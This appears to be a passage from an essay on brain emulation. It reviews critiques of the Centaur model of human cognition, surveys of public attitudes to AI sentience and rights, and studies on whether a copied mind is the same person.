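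Centaur can also make the kinds of errors people make. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges that, in a task where some people plan two steps ahead and others just repeat whatever was rewarded last time, Centaur reproduced the mixture of strategies. It also notes that Centaur has no visual, spatial, sensory or motor abilities.

Critics then tested Centaur on tasks unlike those it had trained on. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in some multiple-choice tasks with "Please choose option A". Any cooperative person would choose A, but Centaur kept giving the answers that had been right for the original task. In an email to Live Science, Ding compared Centaur to a student who has learned tricks for guessing exam answers without understanding the subject. The specialised training probably caused this failure, since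 ordinary language models can follow such a simple instruction. According to Science (2025), other critics found that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* suggests that Centaur may score well by learning patterns in people's responses without knowing what the task is. For example, someone who has pressed the left key nine times in a row will often press it again. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur provides no mechanism for human thought and could probably fit any sufficiently regular data, even data that didn't come from humans.

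*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) makes a wider criticism that applies to all language models used in place of people. It argues that their answers to a new question depend more on how closely its wording resembles familiar questions than on whether it means the same thing. This is a problem because changing one word can reverse a question's meaning.

Centaur is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, like the language model trained on a diary, but it imitates people in general. Its failure with option A therefore gives no reason to expect an emulation to fail in the same way, since an emulation would read the instruction with a copy of a person's brain. The failure does cast doubt on any claim that a system thinks like a person when the evidence is that it matches people's choices on familiar tasks.

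### What the public thinks of copied brains

Few surveys have asked about emulations directly. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, surveyed 1,232 Americans in late 2021 about several kinds of AI, including "exact digital copies of human brains". These copies averaged 3.33 on a five-point scale of moral concern, higher than some other kinds of AI. The question described the copies as exact, and no respondent had encountered one.

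In the same survey, 74.91 per cent agreed that sentient AIs, meaning those with feelings, deserve respect. About 82 per cent wanted to protect such AIs from people who would deliberately cause them pain. Both results concern AIs that are assumed to have feelings, so they don't show whether people would believe an emulation that said it was in pain. Respondents rated the AIs of 2021 at 63 out of 100 for their ability to think analytically and 34 for their capacity for feelings.

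Belief in machine feelings is fairly common. Anthis and colleagues (2024), using surveys from 2021 and 2023, report that one in five American adults in 2023 thought some existing AI was sentient, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. Since many people attribute feelings to AI whose human manner comes largely from imitation, public belief in an emulation's feelings would be poor evidence that its builders had copied those feelings. Sympathy for sentient AI also doesn't make people want it to exist, as 69 per cent supported a ban on it in 2023.

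### Whether the copy is the same person

People could think the friend's emulation had feelings without thinking of it as her. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that someone whose brain was replaced by a digital emulation would die, and 27 per cent thought the person would survive.

*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* describes experiments in which participants' judgements about whether a person survived hardly depended on the details that the researchers varied. The paper concludes that the best explanation is that participants had a very minimal view of what it takes for a person to survive.

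Children seem to doubt that copying a body copies the mind. In 2012 Bruce Hood and colleagues showed five- and six-year-olds a machine that appeared to duplicate a live hamster. The children thought that more of the hamster's physical features than its memories had been copied, and they expected even fewer shared memories when the first hamster had been given a name. Adults who knew how an emulation worked would presumably doubt its memories less, though they might doubt them somewhat more if the person emulated was an old friend.

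People have more trouble with a copy that exists alongside the original or other copies. Earlier experiments had suggested that people would readily count two individuals as the same person. But in later ones, most participants chose a single successor whenever they had any reason to prefer one, and participants said they couldn't really imagine having two perspectives at once. With a thousand copies of the friend, people would find it very hard to keep choosing a single successor.

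People also disagree about practical matters such as obligations. Protzko and colleagues (2023) asked who should meet a person's obligations after their mind and body were separated, as in a brain transplant. Some participants assigned the obligations to whoever had the mind, others to whoever had the body, and others divided them between the two. So if the friend had promised to look after her father, her relatives might disagree about whether the promise bound her emulation, even if they all expected it to phone him on Sunday.
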